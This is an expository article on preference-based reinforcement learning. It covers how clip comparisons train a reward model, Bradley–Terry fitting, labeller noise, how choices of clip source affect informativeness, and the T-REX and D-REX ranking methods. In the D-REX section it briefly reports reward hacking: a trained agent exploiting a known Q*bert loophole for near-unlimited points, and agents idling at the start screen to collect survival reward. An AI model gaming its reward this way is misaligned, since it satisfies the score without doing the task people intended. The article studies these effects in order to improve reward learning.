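# Which Behaviour Clips to Show When Collecting Preferences, and What the Reward Model Learns from Them

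## How comparisons of clips become a reward model

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program that plays a video game, on a task for which nobody has written a scoring rule. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network learns from those picks to score the agent's behaviour, and the agent trains to raise its scores. Researchers began trying the idea on small problems in about 2011. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used Atari games and simulated robots to develop the version that most later research copies.

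In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes its surroundings and chooses an action at each time step, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, and training adjusts the policy until its returns are high. This works when the task comes with a score, as an Atari game does. It works much less well for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues. The designer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and an agent trained on a rough formula will often satisfy it without doing what anyone wanted.

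People can still recognise a good result, but an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could grade. The solution is a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that learns from a modest number of human judgements and then supplies a reward at every step. In the 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

### The loop

Three processes run side by side.

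1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, out of the recorded behaviour and sends them to a labeller, who says which of the two is better.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the labeller's answers, and the new version goes back to the first process.

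The clips keep changing because the policy does. When a robot is learning to walk, the labeller sees flailing in the first batch and something like a gait in a later one.

Each experiment needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human labelling, at three to five seconds per pair. Most of the labellers were contractors who had read a short description of the task. With about 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did when the same algorithms used the true reward. Atari took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The method also worked for a task with no existing reward function. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which were made in under an hour.

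The loop has hardly changed since 2017. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, for a simulated robot arm, but replaces the labeller with a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text). *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also starts from the 2017 set-up, but replaces the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs too much practice for a physical robot.

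### What one answer does to the reward model

The labeller can answer left, right, tie, or "can't tell". Choosing left or right puts all the weight of the label on that clip, a tie splits the weight equally, and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell". The contractors had instructions to choose the clip in which better things happen, and to judge only events they could see in the clip. For the one-legged robot, "better" meant movement to the right, with the height of the robot's centre as the tiebreaker.

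To learn from such answers, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Write R(A) and R(B) for the returns of clips A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The second form is the logistic function of a difference. When the formula uses true returns, that difference is the gap of the pair, and the probability depends only on the gap. Returns of 5 and 3 therefore give the same probability as returns of 105 and 103. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 5 gives 0.993.

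Nobody knows the true returns during training, so the reward model puts its own predictions into the formula. The fit then minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −[ y(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · log P(B preferred to A) ]

Here y(A) and y(B) are the weights of the label, which are 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or a half each for a tie. Suppose the reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each of two clips of the one-legged robot and gets 5 for A, where the robot hops to the right, and 3 for B, where it wobbles on the spot. It therefore predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 0.88. If the labeller does choose A, the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the predicted difference is about seven times as strong as when the labeller chooses A. For a tie,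 the loss is 1.13. The lowest possible loss on a tie is 0.69, which the model reaches when it gives both clips the same total, so ties are informative too, because training on them moves the two totals closer together.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every step does not change the difference between equally long clips. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the model's output to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the policy used it. The label also applies to the clip as a whole. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain the relative order of clips but do not determine a unique reward for each step.

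At a predicted difference of 10, the plain formula puts the chance of a wrong answer at about 1 in 22,000, but people press the wrong key more often than that, however obvious the pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), who extended the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, write this adjustment as replacing P with 0.9 · P + 0.05. The adjustment only lowers the 0.88 of the worked pair to 0.84, but it has a larger effect on slips. A wrong answer at a predicted difference of 10 now adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10, so a single slip can no longer greatly distort the reward model.

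The assumption amounts to 5% wrong answers on the easiest pairs, since a random answer is right half the time. Ibarz and colleagues measured mistake rates of 5 to 10% among their human labellers. Errors at that level did little harm in most of their nine games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. The assumed error rate may be too low for some groups of labellers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between people at around 25%, though two people can disagree without either being mistaken.

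A more basic problem with the formula is that people may not compare clips by the total reward collected in them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit a wall escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because only the scrape is penalised, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions, and found that this predicted human choices in a grid-world driving task better than summed reward did.

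People can also learn to answer as the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained labellers to follow one rule or the other, and their answers conformed closely to it, although in a follow-up the training did not always carry over to a new task. Rewording the question helped in some settings. The 2017 instruction to judge only visible events probably had some of the same effect, since it steers a labeller away from considering the crash that has not happened yet. Most methods still use summed reward, and the gap in true return only approximates the difference a human labeller perceives.

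### Scripted labellers

In most experiments the labeller is a program rather than a person. This scripted labeller adds up the task's true reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. The reward model is trained only on these answers, not on the true reward itself. Christiano and colleagues used both scripted and human labellers, and Ibarz and colleagues used a scripted labeller for most of their runs. A scripted labeller answers instantly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. Because it relies on a known true reward, they can also use that reward to measure how well the final policy does.

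A perfect labeller is also unrealistic, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tests algorithms with simulated labellers that are flawed. The simulated labeller skips a pair if neither clip reaches a minimum return, declares a tie if the difference in return is below a threshold, and otherwise samples an answer from the Bradley–Terry formula. It can also flip the answer with some probability (10% in the paper's tests) and give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning, as a forgetful viewer might. Wrong answers often made the tested algorithms perform much worse. On a four-legged walking task, a labeller that could declare ties or skip pairs was more useful than one that always named the correct winner.

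Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) objected in *Uni-RLHF* that the existing benchmarks for comparisons all relied on scripted labellers, so they collected crowdsourced human labels for 30 tasks. Researchers still use scripted labellers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), for example, scripts several users with different tastes and then corrupts 16% or 28% of their labels.

How well human labels work compared with scripted ones depends on the task. On most Atari games in the 2017 experiments, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. On a four-legged robot, human labels did better because the labellers had been asked to favour an upright stance, which turned out to be a useful hint. Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels did clearly worse in Breakout and Pong, where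 the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven robot datasets of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, but on one walking dataset the score was 108 with scripted labels and 91 with human ones.

Experiments with perfect scripted labellers tend to make close pairs of clips look more informative than they would be with a human labeller. A perfect labeller picks the better clip as reliably when the reward gap is 0.01 as when it is 10. In the racing game Enduro, where points accumulate with speed, the scripted labeller of Ibarz and colleagues picked winners between nearly identical clips that were one point apart. A person would call many such pairs a tie, or guess.

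### Where the clips come from

Christiano and colleagues began by collecting comparisons of clips from an untrained policy with random initial weights. On the robot tasks, these made up 25% of all comparisons, or 175 in a run of 700. On Atari, they were the first 500 comparisons, and the team trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn. This was to lower the risk that the policy would learn something from an untrained reward model that it could not later unlearn.

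All later clips came from the policy being trained. The labelling rate fell during training. On the robot tasks, it was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000) after T frames, so it had halved after 2 million frames and halved again by 6 million. Atari used the same formula with 5 million in place of 2 million. Ibarz and colleagues kept the Atari formula for runs of 50 million steps, which puts slightly more than half of the later labels in the first quarter of the run. The schedule was meant to balance having a decent reward model early on against having fresh labels for the new situations that a better policy reaches, and collecting labels only at the start worked poorly.

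On Atari, the program kept only the latest 3,000 labels. In a run of 5,500, it had discarded the first 500, which were for random clips, well before the end, so the reward model finished its training only on clips generated by the policy.

These proportions were working choices that the 2017 experiments did not compare with others. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues later tried falling, constant and rising schedules with the same total number of labels and found no big difference in most environments. The pattern remains in the imitation code library, which implements the 2017 algorithm. Its manual page, *Preference Comparisons*, gives a default of 10% of comparisons from a randomly initialised agent and a falling rate for the rest.

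Clips can come from elsewhere too:

- **Exploration without a reward:** Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, first train the policy to visit as many different states as it can, because random clips are hard to judge.
- **Demonstrations:** Ibarz and colleagues pair clips of an expert's play with clips of the agent's and label the expert's as better.
- **Deliberately worsened policies:** *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) adds noise to a policy that imitates a demonstrator.
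- **Checkpoints:** *ResponseRank* (2025) samples from saved copies of a policy at several stages of its training.
- **Fixed recordings:** *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) draws clips from an existing dataset, with no further interaction with the environment.
- **Synthetic behaviour:** *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) composes clips with a learned model of the environment, though its labellers give rewards rather than comparisons.

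The loss contains only terms for pairs that a labeller judged, whatever their source. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss means minimising the average mismatch between the preferences in the data and those the model predicts, with each pair weighted by how often it comes up for comparison. If the Bradley–Terry formula can represent the labellers' preferences, the best fit recovers them for the pairs that come up, but the theorem doesn't cover other pairs. The policy also receives predicted reward in situations that no clip has shown, where the prediction depends on how the network extrapolates. This leaves open whether the choice of clips determines the size of the differences a labeller judges, the range of behaviour the answers cover, or how accurate the reward model remains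 once a policy is trained to maximise its scores.

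## How the mix of random and trained clips sets the quality differences a labeller sees

Quality spread is how widely true returns vary among the clips a labeller sees. It can be measured by the variance of clip return, which is the average squared distance between a clip's return and the pool's mean return. When a program draws the two clips of a pair independently, the average squared gap between their returns is exactly twice this variance. Pools with the same variance can still have different distributions of gaps, and the distribution matters more than the variance.

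### From the mix of clips to the mix of pairs

Suppose a clip pool contains random clips and clips from one trained policy ("trained clips" for short), and the trained clips make up a share p of the pool. A program that draws pairs uniformly then produces:

- trained–trained pairs with probability p²
- mixed pairs with probability 2p(1 − p), since either clip can be the trained one
- random–random pairs with probability (1 − p)²

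Write μ_T and σ_T for the mean and standard deviation of return among the trained clips, and μ_R and σ_R for the same quantities among the random clips. The variance of return over the whole pool is

pσ_T² + (1 − p)σ_R² + p(1 − p)(μ_T − μ_R)²

Together, the terms with σ_T² and σ_R² give the average variance within a source. The remaining term comes from the difference between the sources' means. The trained clips' mean is (1 − p)(μ_T − μ_R) above the pool's mean, and the random clips' mean is p(μ_T − μ_R) below it. Averaging the squares of these distances with weights p and 1 − p gives p(1 − p)(μ_T − μ_R)².

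As an example, suppose the random clips have a mean return of 0 and the trained clips a mean of 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. These returns are in log-odds units, so the Bradley–Terry formula applies without rescaling, and each extra unit of difference between two clips' returns multiplies the odds that the labeller picks the better clip by about 2.7. A task's own points need converting to these units first, which the scripted labeller in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does by multiplying the difference by a constant.

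| Share of trained clips | Trained–trained pairs | Mixed pairs | Random–random pairs | Variance of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 4.24 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 10 |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 4.24 |

When half the clips are random and half are trained, half of all pairs contain one of each. The typical quality gap in these pairs is 6, and at that gap the labeller picks the trained clip with probability 0.9975. The difference in quality between the two sources accounts for nine-tenths of the variance in clip quality.

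If 10% of the clips are trained, one pair in 100 compares two trained clips. A run of 700 labels, as in the 2017 robot experiments, would contain about seven such pairs. Clips from the same source differ by 1.1 on average, and a labeller who follows the formula gets a little under three-quarters of those pairs right. About two of the seven labels would therefore favour the worse clip.

The pools with 10% and 90% trained clips have the same quality spread, even though 81% of pairs in the 10% pool compare two clips of bad behaviour and 81% in the 90% pool compare two clips of good behaviour.

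The share of each pair type also depends on whether all the clips are shuffled together before pairing. If a quarter of the clips in a shuffled pool were random, 37.5% of the pairs would match a random clip with a trained one, and about 6% would be random–random. Christiano and colleagues instead compared clips from the untrained policy before training began, so every pair at that stage was random–random.

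The example assumes a generous standard deviation of 1 for random clips. An untrained robot may twitch in much the same way in every clip. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the average gap between two random clips would be about 0.2, and even a labeller who followed the formula perfectly would be close to guessing. In games where points are rare, two clips often both score zero. The scripted labeller used by Christiano and colleagues marked such pairs as ties, which still help the fit as long as they are not too common.

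Other scripted labellers reject many of these pairs. The one in *To Go Far, Go Together*, modelled on *B-Pref*, sets its thresholds for skipping a pair and for declaring a tie as fractions of the pool's average return. Trained clips raise that average, so adding them to the pool makes this labeller reject more random–random pairs.

### How much one label reveals about a gap

A labeller's answer carries little information when it is nearly certain, or when the two clips have equal return and the choice is random. To find how informative the cases in between are, suppose the reward model already ranks every clip correctly and has only the scale of its rewards left to learn. Let s be a number that multiplies all its rewards, with a true value of 1. The labeller picks the better clip with probability P = logistic(sΔ), where Δ is the difference in return between the two clips.

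The standard measure of how much an observation reveals about s is its Fisher information. This is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the answer as s changes. At s = 1 the calculation is short:

1. With probability P the labeller picks the better clip, and the slope is Δ(1 − P).
2. With probability 1 − P the labeller picks the worse clip, and the slope is −ΔP.
3. The average of the squares is PΔ²(1 − P)² + (1 − P)Δ²P², which simplifies to Δ²P(1 − P).

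Δ² is tiny when the gap is small, because rescaling a near-zero difference barely changes it, and P(1 − P) is tiny when the gap is large, because the answer is almost certain at any plausible scale.

Random answers reduce the information from a comparison most when the quality gap is large. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, Q = 0.9P + 0.05 replaces P, and the information becomes [0.9ΔP(1 − P)]² / [Q(1 − Q)].

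| Gap | Probability of picking the better clip | Information per label | Information with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.09 | 0.004 |

The probabilities are those of the plain formula. Without random answers, a label is most informative at a gap of 2.4, where it gives about as much information as five labels at a gap of 6. With random answers, it gives as much as about 70, because the rare wrong choices that would have revealed the size of the larger gap are hard to tell apart from the random ones.

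Theoretical work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a bound on the error in an estimated reward difference. The bound has P(1 − P) in its denominator, so it grows without limit as answers become certain, and the paper recommends comparing items that are fairly close in reward. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a lopsided pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the strength of either.

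An even mix of random and trained clips puts most of its pairs in the wrong places on this curve. Half the pairs have gaps around 6, and most of the rest have gaps below 2. A half-trained policy, for example, could supply a third source with a mean return of 3 and the same standard deviation of 1. If we draw equally from all three sources, four pairs in nine match neighbouring sources, at a typical gap of 3. Two in nine match the worst source with the best, at a typical gap of 6, and the other three in nine have both clips from the same source.

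Averaged over all pairs, including the scatter within each source, a label now gives 0.23 units of information about the scale, up from 0.16. With 10% random answers, it gives 0.11, up from 0.08. The variance of return falls from 10 to 7. The pool with the smaller spread in quality is therefore more informative, because more of the quality gaps between its clips are moderate.

### Equally good clips that differ

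The scale calculation doesn't account for whether the information in a label helps train a good policy. In the pool with only 10% trained clips, a label carries 0.19 units of information about the scale on average, more than in the even mix. By that measure alone, it would be better to show people mostly random clips, even though most of the information in that pool is about which random behaviour is slightly less bad. That information helps train a good policy only if the same differences matter in good behaviour.

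A policy doesn't depend on the overall scale anyway, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. It does depend on how the reward trades one aspect of behaviour against another. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a clip, speed and uprightness, and both weights are really 1. Let d be the list of differences in features between the two clips. The information from one label is then a matrix,

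P(1 − P)ddᵀ

where ddᵀ is the table of products of the entries of d. Shen and colleagues add up this matrix over all labelled pairs. For a neural reward model, they use the outputs of the last hidden layer as the features.

Take two good clips of the one-legged robot. In one it moves fast but leans, and its features are (4, 2). In the other it is slower but upright, with features (2, 4). Both returns are 6, so the gap is 0, P is 0.5, and the label carries no information about the scale. The feature difference is nevertheless d = (2, −2), and the matrix is

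| | Speed | Uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | −1 |
| Uprightness | −1 | 1 |

The amount a label reveals about a particular change in the weights is P(1 − P) times the square of the dot product of that change with d. Raising both weights by 1 gives 0.25 × (2 − 2)² = 0. Raising the weight on speed by 1 and lowering the weight on uprightness by 1 gives 0.25 × (2 + 2)² = 4. The label therefore reveals a good deal about how much uprightness a unit of speed is worth.

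If the labeller chooses the fast clip, the fit puts more weight on speed. If the choices across many such pairs split evenly, the fit converges to equal weights for the two features.

When the fast clip is paired with a random clip whose features are (0, 0), the gap is 6, and the information about the same trade-off is 0.0025 × (4 − 2)², or about 0.01. It would take roughly 400 labels on such mixed pairs to match one label on the two good clips. A mixed pair mainly shows that moving fast and upright is better than lying on the floor, which a reward model can get right with almost any positive weights. The reward model has to learn the fine distinctions that matter once a policy is competent from pairs of good clips.

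The two good clips must also differ in the features in question. If every trained clip came from a policy that always leaned at the same angle, their differences in uprightness would be zero and so would the information about its weight, however many pairs people labelled. (Feature directions that the data never vary are a problem of coverage.)

Shen and colleagues used the matrix to choose comparisons, looking for sets of pairs that make the determinant of the summed matrix large. A large determinant requires some information about every combination of features. In tests with responses from three language models, the reward model learned more per label with this method than when the pairs chosen were those closest to 50:50 or those with the largest predicted difference. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the method tended to compare many points with a single anchor. Existing reward models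 supplied the labels in the language-model tests, so the results don't show how well people would judge the chosen pairs.

### How people answer close and distant pairs

The calculations so far assume that human error follows the formula. Few studies have tested this directly with clips, and those studies are small. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) themselves labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several return gaps. Their labels agreed with the true reward less often as the gap shrank. They knew the tasks well, so ordinary labellers might do worse.

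In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in which people could skip a pair. The two clips in a pair differed by 300, 100 or 10 points on two robot-arm tasks, and by 30, 10 or 1 on a walking task. As the gap grew, people answered more of the pairs, and more of their answers were right.

In a separate trial on the walking task, people labelled pairs of clips that a program had picked for being easy to tell apart. They answered 63% of the pairs, and 87% of their answers agreed with the true reward. For pairs picked because several reward models disagreed about them, people answered 53%, and 67% of their answers agreed with the true reward. The two sets of pairs may also have differed in other ways, so the 20-percentage-point difference in agreement does not isolate the effect of the quality difference between clips.

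People also repeat their choices less consistently when their preference is weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers and repeated the comparisons three days later. They chose the same side again in 17 of the 29 cases they had first marked "slightly better" (59%) and in 34 of the 46 they had marked "much better" (74%). With only 75 pairs, this difference could be chance, but the researchers distrusted the weak preferences enough to test their models only on the strong ones. The inconsistency in strong preferences is also evidence against treating a clear preference as nearly certain, at least for text.

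*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) is relevant to the three-source example. Experts compared reports from six AI research assistants, several of them similar in quality. Agreement was substantially higher when the analysis kept only one strong, one middling and one weak assistant.

Researchers who don't know the true return could use the labeller's speed as a rough guide to the gap between two clips. *ResponseRank* reviews evidence from other kinds of choices, such as between foods, that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. If one labeller chooses the left clip after one second and another chooses it after ten, their labels are identical but their response times suggest different gaps.

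The gap in true return between two clips sometimes poorly predicts the difference people perceive. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of a robot, each with its return displayed above it. In some ambiguous pairs, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower return, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports an even worse mismatch in two existing sets of human labels for a simulated hand that manipulates a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. Guessing would give 50%, so small gaps in true return can't alone explain the 60%. The labellers may have been judging something other than the reward, or something may have gone wrong in the labelling. Wider gaps might not have helped in either case.

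### Why easy pairs still matter

One could object, based on the information table, that mixed pairs waste labels if the labeller picks the trained clip 9,975 times in 10,000. The obvious response would be to drop random clips as soon as a trained policy exists.

Comparisons within each source don't determine the difference in predicted return between the sources. Suppose people label only trained–trained and random–random pairs. Adding 10 points to the predicted return of every random clip changes none of the predicted answers, since each pair contains either two random clips or none. The loss is therefore the same whether the reward model ranks flailing below hopping or above it. Features that the two kinds of clip share may lead the network to the right order, but only labels on mixed pairs require it. Those labels also set how low bad behaviour scores relative to trained behaviour, which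 matters whenever a policy might start with bad behaviour or return to it.

The anchor also supports the rest of the ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) studied language models that judge pairs of texts. They point out that a wrong answer worsens the fit by exactly the size of the gap between the two texts, so errors on close pairs matter little and tend to average out, while errors on distant pairs compress the whole scale.

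In their simulation, every judge agreed with human choices 60% of the time, and the judges differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The recovered ranking got much worse as the errors moved to pairs further apart in quality. They add that pools of uniformly strong or uniformly weak items compress the quality gaps between items. A pool of only random clips or only trained clips has the same problem.

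Results from one real judge, the language model Gemma-3-4B, show how much of a ranking easy pairs can recover. Gemma judged each pair of school texts twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept its verdict on just 9% of the closest quarter of pairs and 46% of the most distant quarter. Its overall ranking still correlated with the human ranking at 0.68, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 72% and 90% of the same groups. However, Gemma could not order the texts in the middle of the ranking, and a reward model that learned only from easy pairs would have the same limitation.

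The value of easy pairs therefore depends on people getting them right, and even a few mistakes can greatly distort the reward scale. With the same 10% of random answers, about 5% of the labels are wrong on the mixed pairs with a gap of 6. If the reward model uses the plain Bradley–Terry formula, as Mu and colleagues do in *CLARIFY*, the gap that best fits those answers is 2.9, whereas a true gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.89. The gap between flailing and hopping thus falls from six times the size of a fine distinction to about three times. Building the random answers into the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this bias when the assumed rate is right.

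Whether errors on close pairs are harmless depends on the kind of error. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) used a small vision-language model to label images from CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The model got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on similar images, and the policy still learned the task, with a return of about −200. When the same share of errors was spread evenly over all pairs, the policy failed, with a return of about −2,240.

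Their simulations of faulty labellers look less reassuring. In one, a program flipped the labels on the pairs that the current reward model scored closest. With 30% of labels flipped this way, a simulated running robot reached a return of 182, compared with 473 when the flips were random. On a walking task, the return was higher when the program flipped the closest pairs (498) than when it flipped pairs at random (363).

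However, the program flipped every label among the closest pairs. A person who can't see a difference guesses and is right half the time, so their errors can average out, but consistently reversed labels can't. People with a mistaken rule of thumb for close calls would be more like the program, so its results are a warning about bias more than about uncertainty.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) consider it realistic that labellers make more errors when clips are more alike. They prove that one limiting form of their loss function has the same best solution with or without such errors, as long as the labeller is right more than half the time on every pair. The proof relies on a symmetry that the usual cross-entropy loss lacks, so the guarantee does not extend to that loss.

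A modest number of mixed pairs is enough to justify placing the trained clips well above the random ones. Suppose the labeller prefers the trained clip in all of 20 mixed pairs. If every reward gap were below 1.8, this would happen less than 5% of the time. A perfect run of 200 raises that limit only to 4.2. With 700 labels and an even mix of clips, about 350 labels would go to mixed pairs, and most of those would confirm again that hopping is better than flailing. About 175 would compare two trained clips and so help distinguish good hopping from better hopping.

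## Clips of graded quality from noise, switching and checkpoints

An even mix of random and trained clips leaves few pairs with a moderate gap in quality, and those pairs are the most informative. To get more of them, researchers need clips of partly competent behaviour. They can replace a growing share of a trained policy's actions with random ones. They can switch between a trained and a random policy within one episode (a full run of the task). They can also record checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training, because early copies behave worse than later ones.

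### Checkpoints with a ranking from outside

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used checkpoints to test a method called T-REX. On the robot tasks, they trained a policy on the true reward for 500 updates, saved a copy every five updates and recorded one run of 1,000 steps from each copy. They kept only some of the worst runs (nine in the hardest setting) and ranked them by true return. A program then cut random pairs of 50-step clips from these runs and labelled the clip from the higher-ranked run as better. Some of these labels are wrong, because a higher-ranked run can still include poor behaviour.

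The aim was to outperform the demonstrations. A reward model that learns which features go with a higher rank may give still higher reward to behaviour better than any it has seen, and a policy trained on it can then surpass the best demonstration. The new policy did so in seven of eight Atari games, including Breakout, where it scored 221 against 32. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 against 13,235.

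T-REX needs ranked demonstrations. When paid online workers compared pairs of Atari demonstrations, with the majority of six answers deciding each pair, they were right on 63% to 88% of pairs. The resulting policy still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Brown and colleagues also ranked the robot checkpoints by age alone, assuming later ones were better, and got results comparable to those from the true ranking in most of their tests.

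Ranking clips by checkpoint age removes the need for a labeller, but the training run that produced the checkpoints still used the true reward, which a real project wouldn't have. Choosing when to save checkpoints also required some knowledge of the learning curve. In Enduro the policy scored nothing for the first 3,000 updates, so the team started saving copies at update 3,100. In Seaquest it learned so quickly that they saved a copy every five updates instead of every 50.

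### D-REX: noise in place of a ranking

Later in 2019, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, by Brown, Goo and Niekum, introduced D-REX, which starts from unranked demonstrations and uses noise in place of the outside ranking.

1. **Clone the demonstrator.** A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, a technique called behavioural cloning. The robot tasks used one demonstration of 1,000 steps, and the Atari games used ten demonstrations each.
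2. **Run the clone at several noise levels.** At noise level ε, the agent takes a uniformly random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise follows the clone. The robots had 20 levels from 0 to 0.95, with five runs at each. The games had five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), with 20 runs at each.
3. **Rank by noise.** The program labels the clip with less noise as the better one. Runs at the same level count as equally good and supply no labels.
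4. **Fit a reward model** to these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each game had 40,000 pairs of clips.
5. **Train a new policy** on the predicted reward, for 1 million steps on the robots and 50 million frames on the games.

On the robot tasks, the program dropped every pair whose noise levels were less than 0.3 apart, which removes 85 of the 190 possible pairings of different levels. When two levels are close, the noisier run often does better by luck, which makes the label wrong, and Brown, Goo and Niekum found that training was more stable without those pairs. The drawback is that the remaining pairs have larger gaps in noise level.

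The demonstrations came from partly trained policies, so there was room to improve on them. The last column of the table below shows results from a check in which the agent received a reward of 1 at every step.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
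| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. These results are from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

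The last column weakens some of the results. For the games, D-REX maps the predicted reward to between 0 and 1, so each extra step of survival adds reward whatever the agent does. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, a reward for survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration, so the noise ranking accounts only for the improvement beyond that. In Q*bert, the D-REX policy had also found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders are better evidence for the ranking, because a reward for survival alone scored below the best demonstration in those games.

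D-REX also needed a little outside judgement. The reward model often gave a small positive reward just for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. The fix was to add four recordings per game of the agent doing nothing and rank them below everything else.

### How far a ranking narrows down the reward

Brown, Goo and Niekum also offer an argument for why rankings help. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Write w for the list of weights and Φ for a clip's feature totals. A label that prefers clip A to clip B then means

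w · (Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0

This inequality cuts the space of possible weights along a flat boundary through zero and keeps one side, called a half-space. If each cut removes half of the wrong weights that are left, then k cuts leave 1/2ᵏ of them, and removing x% takes

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

cuts. For 99%, the formula gives 6.6, so seven comparisons would be enough. For 99.9% it would take ten.

Seven labels seems too few. The derivation assumes that the labels are correct, that the cuts are a random sample of all possible comparisons, and that every wrong set of weights is equally easy to rule out. The last assumption fails even when the cuts are random, because weights that are nearly right disagree with the true ones about very few pairs, so most cuts do not rule them out.

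The rate at which random cuts rule out wrong values of w is easy to calculate with two features. Only the direction of w matters, and a random cut separates a wrong w from the true one with probability a/180°, where a is the angle between them. The wrong w therefore survives k cuts with probability (1 − a/180°)ᵏ, which averages 1/(k + 1) over all directions. Seven random cuts leave 12.5% of the directions on average, compared with 0.8% if each cut removed half, and removing 99% takes 99 cuts. With many features, the early cuts do remove about half each, because most wrong directions are nearly at right angles to the true one, but progress slows as the remaining directions get closer to it.

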